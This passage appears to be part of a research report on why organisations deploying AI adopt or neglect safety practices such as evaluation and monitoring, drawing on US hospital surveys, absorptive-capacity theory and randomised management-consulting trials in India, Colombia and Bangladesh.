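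The question also doesn't define "evaluated", which could mean a careful study like Michigan's or an afternoon reading the supplier's report. Even careful methods can give different results. At Michigan, the new sepsis model scored 0.82 when Wong and colleagues judged it once per hospital stay, but 0.75 when they judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours. The second measure is closer to what a nurse experiences when an alert appears. A hospital that found its model nearly useless and kept using it would also give the same answer as one that found the fault and fixed it.

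In 2024, 15% of respondents didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, 21% didn't know whether anyone had tested them for bias, and 18% didn't know whether anyone monitored them. Huang and colleagues found that the share unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8% in a year. Some of these hospitals probably do test their models. IT staff are accountable for evaluation in only 41% of hospitals, while 66% hold a special committee accountable, and the IT chief may not follow its work closely.

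The survey can also miss shadow AI, the tools that staff use without approval. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (November 2026) describes how a US healthcare organisation blocked an AI clinical decision tool after finding that one doctor had entered information from more than 100 patient records. *The VIBE-HI framework* (2026) cites a survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 29% had an enforced policy for keeping an inventory of their AI. Hospitals without an inventory can only guess when they answer "most of our models".

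About half of hospitals didn't respond to the survey in 2024, and Huang and colleagues found that non-respondents tended to be smaller, more rural and independent. Statisticians correct for this by giving more weight to similar hospitals that did answer, but this doesn't help if hospitals that tested their AI well were more likely to reply. The survey probably overstates how much good testing goes on, though it is still a far better guide than the vendor surveys of other industries. Respondents also seem to have settled who is responsible for evaluating models, since only 3% said that nobody was accountable. In Splunk's survey, the lack of a clear owner was a common complaint.

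### Generative AI is spreading faster than the evidence on testing

The newest results also cover foundation models. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyses answers from 2,203 hospitals in 2025 and finds that 77% used generative AI, which produces text or images, and 69% used predictive models. Counting only generative AI tools linked to the records system, the share of hospitals using them almost doubled, from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025.

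The most common application, used in 73% of hospitals, is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Generative AI also drafts messages to patients in 42% of hospitals and discharge summaries in 34%. Use within each hospital may be limited. HIT Consultant (2026) reports a Deloitte survey in which about 30% of health systems ran generative AI at scale in some areas and only 2% throughout the organisation.

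Richwine and colleagues report what hospitals use and who supplies it, but not whether anyone tests it. There are reasons to doubt that testing has kept up. About 12% of hospitals use generative AI without using any predictive model, so they have had no practice with predictive models, which are easier to test. Small, remote hospitals were less likely than others to use predictive models, but the difference for generative AI was not statistically significant. The gap in use between independent hospitals and those in a group is also smaller for generative AI than for predictive models. The spread of generative AI to these hospitals may be good for their patients, but it is harder to test, and these hospitals reported the least testing.

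Everson and colleagues found that 40% of hospitals that did all three kinds of check on their predictive models were using generative AI in 2024, compared with 61% of those that did only one. They suggest that the careful hospitals were waiting for better evidence. Carelessness alone doesn't explain early adoption, though, because only 28% of hospitals that did none of the checks were using generative AI.

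An AI-drafted consultation note is harder to assess than a sepsis score because somebody has to compare it with what the doctor and patient said, and a fluent, almost complete note can still leave out an allergy. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork and found that output could be good on average but still contain serious errors and need a lot of checking. Some clinicians quoted in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (2026) said their hospital's trial of note-taking tools was too short to assess the tools properly.

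Hospitals are at least setting up committees and rules. In a 2025 survey of finance chiefs, 70% said their health system had some process for governing AI, up from 41% in 2024, though only half had enough resources to introduce AI tools, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*. Those committees may soon have far more to review, because in March 2026 Epic announced Agent Factory, which lets hospital staff build AI agents without writing code.

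### Can small hospitals share the testing?

Even with enough staff, a small hospital would struggle to test a sepsis model alone because it sees too few cases. Suppose it admits 1,000 patients a year, 4% of them develop sepsis, and the model catches 24 of those 40 cases. The hospital would estimate that the model catches 60% of cases, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. It couldn't tell a model that catches 75% of cases from one that catches 45%. Ten such hospitals pooling their records would have 400 cases and a margin of about five points. They would also need only one analyst and one agreed definition of sepsis.

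Pooling results from ten hospitals can hide one where the model fails. This matters less for false alarms, because a small hospital can count its own. With 960 patients who don't have sepsis, it can measure a false alarm rate of 12% to within about two percentage points, then adjust the alert level to what its nurses can handle.

Hospital groups already share testing in this way, which probably helps explain why their members report so much more of it. For other hospitals, Richwine and colleagues point to the Health AI Partnership, which runs a network of sites working on how to put AI into practice, and to the federal Rural Health Transformation Program, which could pay for AI skills in rural hospitals. Both seem closer to training and funding than to a laboratory that would test a model for a small hospital, and they give no figures on how many hospitals either program reaches.

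Hospitals can also share reports of failures. ECRI, a non-profit that investigates problems with medical equipment, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). One hospital's report could warn hundreds of others that use the same model, including those too small to have found the fault themselves. But missed cases are hard to spot. When a model gives a low score to a patient who turns out to have sepsis, no alarm sounds, and the hospital learns of the failure only if somebody later checks the score.

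## What lets an organisation take in a practice from outside?

Independent American hospitals that use predictive models are much less likely than hospitals in large groups to test them for accuracy, even though they can read the same guidance on testing AI and often buy the same sepsis model. Money probably explains part of the gap. Researchers who study organisations disagree about what else might stop an organisation from taking up a good practice. It may lack background knowledge, or close contact with somebody who already does the work. It may see no reward, or it may only want to look as if it has changed.

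### Learning depends on what a firm already knows

Cohen and Levinthal (1990) give the best-known explanation in *Absorptive Capacity*. They define absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it, and argue that it depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. They start from how individuals learn. In one study they cite, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than beginners did, partly because they already understood the underlying concepts.

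The insurer's claims handlers probably check one another's decisions already, so they would quickly see the point of a test set with agreed answers. But if none of them has worked with statistical samples, they may not understand the warning that 50 tests without a failure can't rule out a 5% failure rate.

A firm's capacity is also more than the sum of its employees' knowledge. Suppose the insurer sends its compliance officer on a course about AI monitoring. Cohen and Levinthal call such a person a gatekeeper, who follows outside developments and translates them for colleagues. The colleagues still need enough background to understand the translation. In a fast-changing field, relying on a single gatekeeper may also work poorly, because nobody knows in advance which department will need a given piece of news.

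Hiring experts or consultants helps less than managers might hope, because much of the useful knowledge combines technical skill with familiarity with the firm's routines, which people acquire only by working there. For example, a contractor at an insurer may know how to run tests but not which policy exclusions customers misunderstand.

Cohen and Levinthal's most worrying claim is that a firm with no background in a field can't tell which developments matter, so it sees no reason to invest, and catching up gets more expensive every year. They call this "lockout". Language models may weaken it, since the insurer can now ask one to explain the statistics or write the test script, but someone at the insurer still has to know to ask.

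### Why free guidance may be worth little

Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, had already put the idea into an equation for the knowledge that a firm gains:

z = M + γ(θΣM_others + T)

Here z is the firm's gain in knowledge and M is its own investment in research. ΣM_others is the total research of the other firms in its industry, and θ, between 0 and 1, is the share of that research that leaks out. T is useful knowledge from outside the industry, such as the work of universities and government laboratories. The firm can use only a fraction γ, also between 0 and 1, of the available knowledge in the brackets. This fraction is its absorptive capacity. The firm's own research raises γ, and a harder subject lowers it.

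For AI safety, M is the insurer's own work on testing its assistant, and T includes the guides and free tools that developers and governments publish. In this invented example, other insurers have done 50 units of work, half of which becomes public, and T is 75, so the outside knowledge is 0.5 × 50 + 75 = 100 units. Our small insurer has M = 1 and γ = 0.02, and gains 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3 units. With the same outside knowledge, a large insurer with M = 10 and γ = 0.4 gains 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 50 units.

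If developers and governments publish twice as much, T rises to 150. The small insurer's gain rises to 4.5 and the large one's to 80, which widens the gap between them. If the small insurer instead doubles its own work, and this raises its γ to 0.06, it gains 2 + 0.06 × 100 = 8 from the original guidance. If γ rose only to 0.03, the gain would be 5, still more than from doubling the guidance. If γ didn't rise at all, the gain would be 4, and doubling the guidance would be better. The argument for training deployers therefore depends on whether doing some of the work teaches them to use what others know.

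Aghion and Jaravel (2015) draw a similar conclusion about countries in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*. Countries with little absorptive capacity can't use new knowledge and fall further behind. When that capacity is very low, more outside knowledge may not give them more reason to build it.

Cohen and Levinthal's 1990 test of the theory is indirect. If firms do research partly to learn from others, they should spend more on it where outside knowledge is useful but hard to absorb. They looked at research spending between 1975 and 1977 in 1,719 business units of 318 American firms. Spending was higher where basic sciences such as physics and chemistry mattered more to an industry's progress. It was slightly lower where applied sciences mattered more, and applied findings are usually closer to a company's needs and so easier to use. This suggests that firms spend as if learning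 took effort. It doesn't show that the firms that spent more learned more, and 1970s manufacturers with laboratories are very different from an insurer deploying a chatbot.

Research by Lenox and King bears more directly on the spread of practices. As *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity* (Volberda, Foss and Lyles, 2009) describes it, managers helped a new practice spread inside a firm by providing information about it. The information had more effect where people had related experience, as the equation implies, and less where they could already learn from colleagues who had adopted the practice.

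The economists Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, also criticise the equation because it implies that the harder a subject is, the more a firm's own research helps it learn. In their model, preparation helps most at middling difficulty, because a firm can use the easiest knowledge without preparing and can't absorb the hardest even if it prepares. For claims handlers, writing good test cases is probably of middling difficulty, but testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons would be beyond them however much they studied.

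When a practice is easy to adopt, a firm can absorb nearly all of it whatever the firm already knows (γ is close to 1). Cohen and Levinthal expect an innovation that comes fully built into equipment to spread faster than one that needs expertise from its users. Default protections work this way, which helps explain why a model's trained refusals reach thousands of companies that have never tested anything.

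### Where transfers get stuck

A firm can fail at several points between hearing of a practice and using it. *Absorptive capacity* (Zahra and George, 2002) divides the process into four steps: acquiring knowledge, assimilating it, transforming it and exploiting it. The insurer acquires knowledge when somebody downloads an evaluation guide, and assimilates it when the staff understand why each test needs an agreed answer. It transforms the knowledge by combining it with what it already knows, for instance by writing a test about the 2019 flood clause. It exploits the knowledge when it postpones a launch because of a bad result.

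Zahra and George call the first two steps potential capacity and the last two realised capacity. Most surveys of deployers measure something close to potential capacity, such as whether managers think monitoring is important. The developers Gao and colleagues studied could name many risks, but fewer than half of those interviewed described monitoring a model's inputs and outputs.

In *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, Szulanski (1996) measured what makes it hard to copy a successful practice, such as a procedure for developing software, from one part of a company to another. He surveyed eight companies, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. For each transfer, he sent questionnaires to the unit that had the practice, the unit receiving it and a third party. The 271 questionnaires he got back covered 122 transfers of 38 practices.

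The respondents rated nine possible obstacles, and how much trouble the transfer had caused, from before the decision to go ahead through to routine use. Szulanski then used canonical correlation, which finds the weighted mix of obstacles that best matches a weighted mix of difficulties. The two mixes had a correlation of 0.87. The receiving unit's lack of absorptive capacity had the largest weight, 0.53. Causal ambiguity, meaning that nobody can say exactly why the practice works, had a weight of 0.34, and a distant or laborious relationship between the two units had 0.33. Lack of motivation had a weight of only 0.18 in the receiving unit and 0.05 in the unit that was supposed to share the practice.

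This result was surprising because managers usually blame such failures on jealousy or resistance to change. The study has weaknesses, some of which Szulanski points out. Its design is correlational, and it largely leaves out transfers that companies had abandoned. Because many answers were incomplete, the main analysis used only 87 of the 271 questionnaires, although the same three obstacles still ranked highest when he dropped one measure, which let him use 142. He also chose companies that had strong reasons to share practices and were already trying to. Motivation will look less important in a sample where nearly everyone has some, and many deployers may have much less.

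Still, the insurer faces all three obstacles. Its staff have little background in testing. Even a good guide can't fully explain how an experienced reader of transcripts notices that something is wrong. And the insurer has no working relationship with the frontier developer, only with a contractor. Szulanski expected transfers inside a company to be easier than those between companies, because internal transfers involve fewer legal and confidentiality problems.

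Adapting a practice while learning it may make it harder to adopt. Jensen and Szulanski, in *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, analysed 122 transfers within companies and found that cross-border transfers were harder when the practice was adapted, the opposite of what they had expected. The difficult transfers may have been the ones that needed adapting, but if adaptation is the cause, a deployer should copy the procedure closely at first and change only the content. The insurer, for example, has to write its own test cases but doesn't need its own method for deciding how many are enough.

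### Is absorptive capacity a circular idea?

The main criticism of absorptive capacity is that researchers measure it loosely, and sometimes by its own results. If the evidence that a firm could absorb a practice is that it did, the concept explains nothing. Over 10,000 publications had cited the concept by about 2011, according to *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines*. Volberda and colleagues report that a 2006 review found researchers taking it for granted without stating their assumptions. *Absorptive Capacity* (Van den Bosch, van Wijk and Volberda, 2003) points out that the causes researchers study depend partly on what data they can get.

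Some measures of absorptive capacity are hard to separate from the results it is meant to explain. Volberda and colleagues describe a study of drug companies that used each firm's patents, new products and reputation, but new products are among the things absorptive capacity is supposed to produce. Szulanski used a questionnaire to ask whether the receiving unit had the skills and technical competence for the practice. Respondents answered four to eight months after the unit had started using it, on the same form as questions about how the transfer had gone. Anyone who had just watched a transfer go badly would be inclined to say that the unit hadn't been competent.

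If a firm's capacity comes from the capacity it had before, the theory also leaves unclear how a firm with none could get started.

Researchers can avoid the circularity by measuring background knowledge before the practice arrives, using facts that don't depend on the outcome. They could record whether each deployer employs anyone who has tested software or audited samples, then check a year later which deployers test their AI. The hospital surveys come fairly close to this, since hospitals that had built their own models tested more. But hospitals with high operating margins also tested more, so money may explain both the model-building and the testing.

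### Why prevention spreads slowly

Some practices spread slowly even among people who could easily carry them out. Everett Rogers, who founded much of the research on how innovations spread, found that people adopt an innovation sooner if it seems better than what they do now (relative advantage), if it fits their habits and values (compatibility), if it is simple, if they can try it on a small scale (trialability), and if they can see the results (observability).

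Preventive practices do badly on several of these features. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, explains that they spread slowly partly because their rewards come late. The reward is also hard to see, because it is an event that doesn't happen. A homeowner who buys flood insurance and has ten dry years may feel that the money was wasted. Bertrand (2004), in *Diffusion of Innovations and HIV/AIDS*, used the same features to analyse why the behaviour that spreads HIV is difficult to change.

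A deployer can learn little from its own experience about whether safety practices work, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of a serious AI incident each year, and good safety practices cut this to 2%. After five years, about 77% of companies without the practices will have had no incident, compared with 90% of companies with them. Most managers who did without the practices will conclude that they didn't need them. A researcher would need nearly 600 companies of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year.

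The table scores the three safety practices on Rogers's features for a company like the insurer. The scores come from reasoning rather than measurement, and a survey of managers might well give different ones.

| Feature | Evaluation | Monitoring | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | Medium: finds faults before launch and speeds up model changes | Low: the work recurs every month and most alerts are false | Low until something goes wrong, then high |
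| Compatibility | Medium: handlers already check claims, but seldom with statistics | Medium: IT staff keep logs, but reading customers' conversations raises privacy concerns | High: many firms already plan for fires and computer failures |
| Simplicity | Low: correct answers and sample sizes are both hard to settle | Medium: software can collect the logs, but people have to judge them | High for writing a plan, lower for carrying it out |
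| Trialability | High: 50 cases on one assistant will do | High: a handler can read 100 conversations for a month | Medium: an exercise takes an hour, but few firms will rehearse a real shutdown |
| Observability | Medium: there is a score, though a clean one proves little | Medium: caught incidents are visible and missed ones aren't | Low: good and bad plans look alike until somebody needs them |

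Based on these scores, many deployers will probably start evaluating but stop at a small test set. Monitoring is more likely to lapse after a few uneventful months. Incident response is the most awkward case because a plan is easy to write, but nobody can see whether it would work.

Suppliers and managers can change some of the scores. A supplier that builds in logging makes monitoring simpler. A manager who reports each month that reviewers caught four wrong refusals, and how each would have affected a customer, gives staff a visible success.

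### Adopting for appearances

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because customers, regulators and the public expect them to, whether or not the structures help with the work. The organisation gains legitimacy while its staff carry on much as before. Meyer and Rowan called this separation between official structure and daily work "decoupling". A deployer that decouples a safety practice from its daily work ends up with paper adoption.

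Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations in the same field grow alike because of pressure from the law and powerful partners, copying in times of uncertainty, and the influence of professions whose members have similar training. Our insurer could face all three. A large corporate client might demand an AI policy before renewing its contract. The insurer's managers, unsure what a good policy looks like, might copy a competitor's. Its new compliance officer might bring a template from a previous job.

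Companies probably copy each other's documents more than their practices, because they can copy only what they can see. The insurer can read a competitor's published AI principles, but it can't watch the competitor's claims handlers argue over a test case. Professional training is a more promising way to spread practices, since auditors and software testers learn to carry out procedures as well as write them down.

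A firm may sign a policy in good faith and then find that nobody has the time or skill to follow it. A policy that exists only on paper can still take effect later if the person appointed to look after it starts asking for results. But a firm that already has a certificate or policy to show its clients has one less reason to do the work they require.

### How could evidence separate the explanations?

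| Explanation | What it predicts for deployers | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Absorptive capacity | Those with staff who already test software or audit samples take up evaluation sooner, and free guides help them most | Companies with no such background use the same guides just as well |
| Szulanski's obstacles | Months of close work with an experienced tester change more than instructions or bonuses do | Payment or orders, without any help, change practice as much as coaching does |
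| Rogers on prevention | Safety practices spread more slowly than AI itself, and faster after an incident that managers can see | Testing and monitoring spread as fast as the AI tools, and visible incidents make no difference |
| Adoption for appearances | Outside pressure produces policies quickly, but little testing unless somebody checks | Companies that write a policy under pressure soon test as much as volunteers do |

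More than one of these explanations can be true, and it is rarely possible to tell from a single survey which ones apply. In the Cequence survey, nearly all respondents were at least somewhat confident about their agents' access, but only about a third gave each agent the minimum access it needed. The others may not know how to set permissions properly, may have seen no harm from loose ones, or may mainly want to reassure their clients.

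Experiments can separate some of the reasons organisations fail to adopt a practice. If researchers give free coaching to randomly chosen firms and the practice takes hold, as in the trial that sent consultants into Indian textile factories, lack of knowledge was a large part of the problem. If the firms learn the practice and then drop it, the problem lies more in rewards or in what outsiders check. Studies of doctors who know a guideline, agree with it and still don't follow it also help separate these causes, because lack of knowledge can't explain the doctors' behaviour.

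## What happened when firms were taught better management?

The trial in the Indian textile factories is the best-known experiment in which researchers taught good practice to some firms and not to others. The researchers, mostly economists at Stanford University and the World Bank, wanted to know whether management helps explain why some firms are so much more productive than others. From 2008 to 2010 they paid for a large international consultancy to work with 17 family-owned firms near Mumbai. The firms wove cotton fabric in 28 plants and had about 270 employees on average, slightly more than our smaller insurer.

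### The Indian trial

The consultants listed 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as servicing machines before they break, recording faults in the cloth by type, and meeting daily to discuss them. At the start, the plants used about a quarter of these practices. Of the plants due to receive help, 93% recorded faults, but only 29% checked the records daily or by type of fault, and none had a standard way of acting on them. An AI deployer that logs every conversation but never reads the logs is in a similar position.

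The economists could afford to study 20 of the plants closely. Consultants spent a month diagnosing each one, then gave its managers a detailed analysis and recommendations. Six plants, picked at random, got little more than that. The other 14 got four more months of help, with a consultant working on each plant for about 15 days a month. The consultant set up the new procedures with the plant's managers, sat in on the first daily meetings and advised on how to run later ones.

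The six plants that received only the diagnosis and recommendations raised their use of the 38 practices by 12 percentage points. The 14 that also received four months of help raised it by 38 points, from about 26% to 63%. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) puts the productivity gain at 17% in the first year. Output rose by 9.4%, faults in the cloth fell by roughly half, and profits rose by an estimated $325,000 per plant a year, according to *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, a summary by the research non-profit Innovations for Poverty Action. The economists inferred profits from quality, stock and output because the owners would not show them their accounts.

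Even at the six comparison plants, consultants spent about 15 days diagnosing each plant's own problems. That is far more help than a deployer gets from a system card or a free testing guide, so documents alone would probably have produced a gain of less than 12 points.

### Why hadn't the firms done it already?

Putting the practices in place cost less than $3,000 per firm, excluding the consultants' fees, while the firms invested an average of $880,000 each over the two-year trial. Lack of cash therefore doesn't explain why they had ignored the practices. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011) describe how the consultants asked about each missing practice and recorded why the firm hadn't adopted it.

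Before the trial, the plants that were to receive help lacked 74% of the practices. Their owners had never heard of 18.5% of the practices, mostly newer methods such as regular review meetings and written operating procedures. They knew about another 44.4% but wrongly thought these weren't worth the trouble. Many owners correctly said their cloth was as good as their neighbours', but the neighbours' cloth was also poor. Another 10.3% were missing because the owner was short of time, lacked ability or procrastinated. Owners worked 68 hours a week on average.

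Seven months into the programme, the plants that received help knew about every practice on the list. Mistaken beliefs took longer to change, and still blocked 30% of the practices after nine months. The consultants made the most progress by trying a practice on a few machines and showing the owner the results. An insurer that doubts whether its assistant needs testing might likewise be persuaded by seeing 50 of the assistant's own conversations graded.

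The consultants chose the list of practices and also decided which beliefs counted as mistaken. They agreed with a plant's decision not to adopt a practice in only 0.5% of cases. That figure is probably too low, since when plants dropped a practice in later years, about a third of the time they did so because they had decided it wasn't worthwhile.

### Eight years later

In 2017 the economists went back with the same consultancy, and all 17 firms agreed to take part. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports that the helped plants had dropped about half the practices they had adopted, but that a large gap between them and the comparison plants remained. According to the working paper behind that article (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018), use of the practices in the helped plants had risen from 25% to 60% and then fallen to 46%, a loss of 40% of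 the gain. In the comparison plants it had risen from 28% to 40% and then fallen to 32%, a loss of 66%.

These figures make the longer programme look more effective per hour than it did at first. The comparison plants had about 225 hours of consulting, and the helped plants about 733. In the short run, both groups gained about five percentage points per 100 hours. After eight years, the comparison plants had kept 1.8 points per 100 hours and the helped plants 2.9. With so few plants the difference could be chance, but a funder choosing between brief advice for many deployers and long help for a few should compare the gains that last.

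Some practices were more likely to last than others. The table gives the share of plants using six of them in the firms that had help.

| Practice | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording faults by type | 25% | 85% | 95% |
| Servicing machines before they break | 40% | 70% | 95% |
| Daily meeting with the production team about efficiency | 5% | 70% | 80% |
| Checking the fault records every day | 30% | 100% | 50% |
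| Analysing the fault records and planning action | 5% | 70% | 30% |
| Displaying standard procedures for quality staff | 5% | 60% | 0% |

Nearly all the plants went on recording faults, but many stopped studying the records. The written procedures on the wall disappeared completely. The plants continued the daily work that kept the looms running, probably because a stopped loom costs money that same day. If deployers behave the same way, they will keep logging after they stop reading the logs each week, and their incident plans may disappear.

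Between 2011 and 2017, the plants that had received help dropped 16.7% of all the practices on the list. A change of plant manager accounted for 9.9 points of that, directors having less time for the plant for 3.9, and practices being judged to have no benefit for 2.9. One departure could undo much of the programme, and an insurer would face the same risk if a single compliance officer ran all its AI monitoring. Teaching two people and having someone above them ask for the results each month would be safer.

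Before returning, the economists and consultants guessed that the helped plants would be using 40% of the practices, which proved too low. Still, all of the helped plants raised their overall scores up to 2011 and then slipped back, rather than continuing to improve on their own as admirers of Toyota's methods might have hoped. The helped firms used more consultants than the comparison firms and adopted better marketing, which the original programme had not covered. The economists estimate that output per worker was 35% higher than in the comparison firms, though they inferred this from looms per employee.

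### Practices spread inside firms

The owners copied the new practices to their other plants. Five plants in the helped firms never had a consultant, but they gained 17.5 points by August 2010, more than the comparison plants gained from a month of diagnosis. By 2017 these five plants used about as many of the practices as the plants that had received help.

Better management spread little from one firm to another. Over 100 other plants around Mumbai did not, on average, change their management practices between 2008 and 2011, and Bloom and colleagues found no comparison firm that said it had learned from a firm that was taught. This fits the evidence from American hospitals, where members of a group test their predictive models far more often than independent hospitals do. Teaching one member of a group may reach the rest, but teaching one independent insurer will probably not help its competitors.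 Contractors are promising firms to teach, because one that builds assistants for 30 insurers can take a good testing routine from one client to the next, somewhat as an owner of 30 plants can.

Once owners had daily figures on stock and quality, they also worried less about theft and let plant managers make more decisions. A deployer with good monitoring might likewise trust its AI agent with more decisions. That would be reasonable if the monitoring works, but the extra autonomy would offset some of the safety gained.

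### Can it be done more cheaply?

The Indian consulting would have cost about $250,000 per firm at market prices. Colombia's government wanted something it could afford for many firms, so it tried two cheaper versions on 159 makers of car parts, half of which had 40 employees or fewer. *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting* (Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie, 2020) describes how researchers sorted the firms into sets of three with similar size, location, productivity and management, then randomly assigned one firm from each set to each of three groups. Every firm received a diagnosis and an improvement plan.

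One group got nothing further. In another, local consultants spent 500 hours with each firm, for about $29,000 per firm. The remaining firms met in groups of three to eight and had 408 hours with the consultants, for about $10,500 per firm. The staff in charge of each area attended, so one firm's production manager could compare experiences with another's.

A year later, the comparison firms were using 56% of 141 management practices, and both kinds of help had raised firms' use by 8 to 9 percentage points. The two kinds of help later seemed to have different effects. *Group Consulting Continues to Benefit Firms after a Decade* (Iacovone, McKenzie and Maloney, 2026) used government records to follow the firms for eight to ten years. Firms that had met in groups had 55% higher sales and 48% higher profits than the comparison firms. By September 2024, 75% of the comparison firms were still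 in business, and the survival rate was about 13 percentage points higher for firms that had met in groups.

The 55% figure counts closed firms as having no sales, so it combines survival with growth. IPA's *Group Consulting Produces Lasting Economic Gains for Auto Parts Firms in Colombia* presents it as the gain among surviving firms, but the estimate for survivors is about 28% and much less certain. Firms that had one-to-one help saw long-run gains in sales and profits about half as large as those of firms taught in groups, and the gains from one-to-one help could be zero. The researchers also couldn't rule out that both methods work equally well. The safest conclusion is that group consulting, which cost a third as much, did at least as well as one-to-one help.

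Firms in the same group tended to improve the same practices. Having a member that already excelled at a practice made no difference, so firms seem to have learned by working on problems together rather than by copying the best firm. Group members also learned how they compared with other firms, which many managers misjudge. On a five-point scale, Colombian managers rated their own firms 3.76 on average, while trained interviewers rated them 2.50. American managers' ratings were much closer to the interviewers', at 3.57 against 3.32.

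Half a dozen small insurers could share one experienced tester in the same way. Each could bring a batch of graded conversations, with customers' details removed, and learn whether its assistant's error rate was unusual. Iacovone and colleagues note that firms can't buy this kind of help, perhaps because nobody wants to pay to join a group of weak firms. The researchers think governments should organise it. A trade association could also do so.

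Other programmes have done worse. A different consulting scheme in Colombia, meant to raise exports and productivity, had no effect or a harmful one. In two studies that Bloom and colleagues cite, firms much smaller than the Indian weavers received light consulting and gradually abandoned the new practices over the next three years. Many deployers are closer in size to those firms and are also more likely to get light consulting.

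### Study trips and job changes

In the 1950s the United States paid for Italian managers to visit American factories under the Marshall Plan, its aid programme for post-war Europe. American experts then advised the managers' firms in Italy. The economist Michela Giorcelli compared firms that took part with firms that applied but missed out because of an unexpected budget cut. In an early version of her paper, the productivity gain was 15.3% after one year and 31.2% after ten. The firms that sent managers did better for at least 15 years.

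Other Italian firms received modern machines through the same programme, and Giorcelli found that their gains were short-lived. This wasn't a randomised trial, and firms that apply for study trips are presumably keen to learn. Still, the contrast suggests that giving deployers free testing software may not be a substitute for training them.

Practices also travel when people change jobs. Nicholas Bloom and other economists surveyed about 35,000 American factories with the US Census Bureau in 2010 and 2015 for *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (2019). When a very large new plant opened in a county, management improved at existing plants there, mainly in industries that often exchange managers with the new plant's industry. About 40% of the variation in management practices was between plants of the same firm, so American companies copy less from one site to another than the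 Indian owners did. Hiring a claims manager who has already run a good test set elsewhere may help a deployer more than a course would, although in India a new manager was the most common reason for losing a practice.

### Foreign buyers and factory safety in Bangladesh

Firms were free to refuse the help that all these programmes offered. The closest parallel to a powerful company pushing safety along a supply chain comes from Bangladesh. After the Rana Plaza garment factory collapsed in 2013, killing 1,134 workers, the government required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, and many large clothing companies promised to enforce the rule on their suppliers.

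Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, ran a trial with 29 of these buyers, including Walmart and Target, in 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. The buyers enforced the rule immediately in a randomly chosen half of the factories and later in the rest. Enforcement meant a little training for committee members and six months of close checking through compulsory reports, calls, emails and visits.

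The committees in the enforced factories met more often and assessed more risks. An index of compliance rose by 0.22 standard deviations, and an index of physical safety and awareness, based partly on an independent inspection checklist, rose by 0.16. These effects are small. A gain of 0.16 would move an average factory from the middle of the ranking past about 6% of the others. In the 62 factories with usable records, the share of workers visiting the factory clinic fell by 15% to 16%. There was no detectable harm to wages, employment or productivity.

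The number of injuries in the factories' official registers rose slightly because workers reported more minor ones. Boudreau had expected this and so relied more on inspections and clinic visits, which depend less on people's willingness to report. Anyone who tries to measure whether training makes deployers safer will face the same problem. Researchers could avoid it by sending the same test questions to every deployer's assistant.

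In Bangladesh, the gains in compliance and safety came almost entirely from factories that were already well managed. The badly managed ones did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. In Colombia, the firms with the weakest management seem to have benefited most from the groups. Among firms that started in the bottom quarter, 92% of group members survived, compared with about 60% of comparison firms. The outcomes and industries were different, but so was the support, as the Colombian firms received 408 hours of help and the Bangladeshi factories mostly received checks. A demand may be enough for a firm with the capacity to respond, but a weak firm probably needs to be shown how. The result also fits the idea of absorptive capacity.

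It is unclear how long the effects lasted. Four to five months after the first measurement, compliance was still higher, but the difference in the safety index was no longer statistically significant. Deaths and severe injuries were too rare for the trial to measure, and serious AI incidents would also be too rare to measure in a trial with 84 deployers.

In AI, the power also lies with the deployer, because it is the customer, as the clothing companies were for the factories. A factory that lost Walmart's orders would suffer, but an insurer that found a frontier developer's testing demands tiresome could move to a rival model. A large employer that buys cover from the insurer, or an insurer that hires a contractor, is a closer equivalent of Walmart.

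### Does the comparison hold?

The Indian firms had a strong reason to keep the practices, since fewer faults in the cloth meant more profit. With AI safety, much of the benefit goes to people outside the firm that deploys the AI. Suppose the four incidents the insurer's monitoring catches each month are all wrongful refusals worth $2,000 each. Correcting them would take staff time and cost the insurer $96,000 a year in payments to policyholders that it would not otherwise have made. The insurer may avoid complaints, fines and bad publicity, but those benefits are less certain than the payments.

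Other checks do pay for themselves. An insurer loses money when its assistant promises cover that doesn't exist, and a good test set lets it move to a better or cheaper model sooner. Deployers left to themselves will therefore probably learn to catch errors that cost them money before those that cost their customers money. Boudreau suggests that factories may not have set up safety committees voluntarily because they saw no clear benefit to themselves. In India, even profitable practices took months of help to establish. Unprofitable practices need that help too, but it is less likely to be enough.

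Seventeen firms is also a very small sample, and only 11 of them had the full programme. The economists checked their results with a permutation test. There are 12,376 ways to choose 11 firms from 17, so they could recalculate the effect for many of these choices and see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the real one. In the 2011 analysis, this happened about 2% of the time for faults in the cloth, 10% for output and 14% for stock. For the gap in the use of practices in 2017, it happened 0.7% of the time. The trial is therefore much better evidence that help changes what firms do than that it makes them more productive, and the effect on what firms do matters more for AI deployers.

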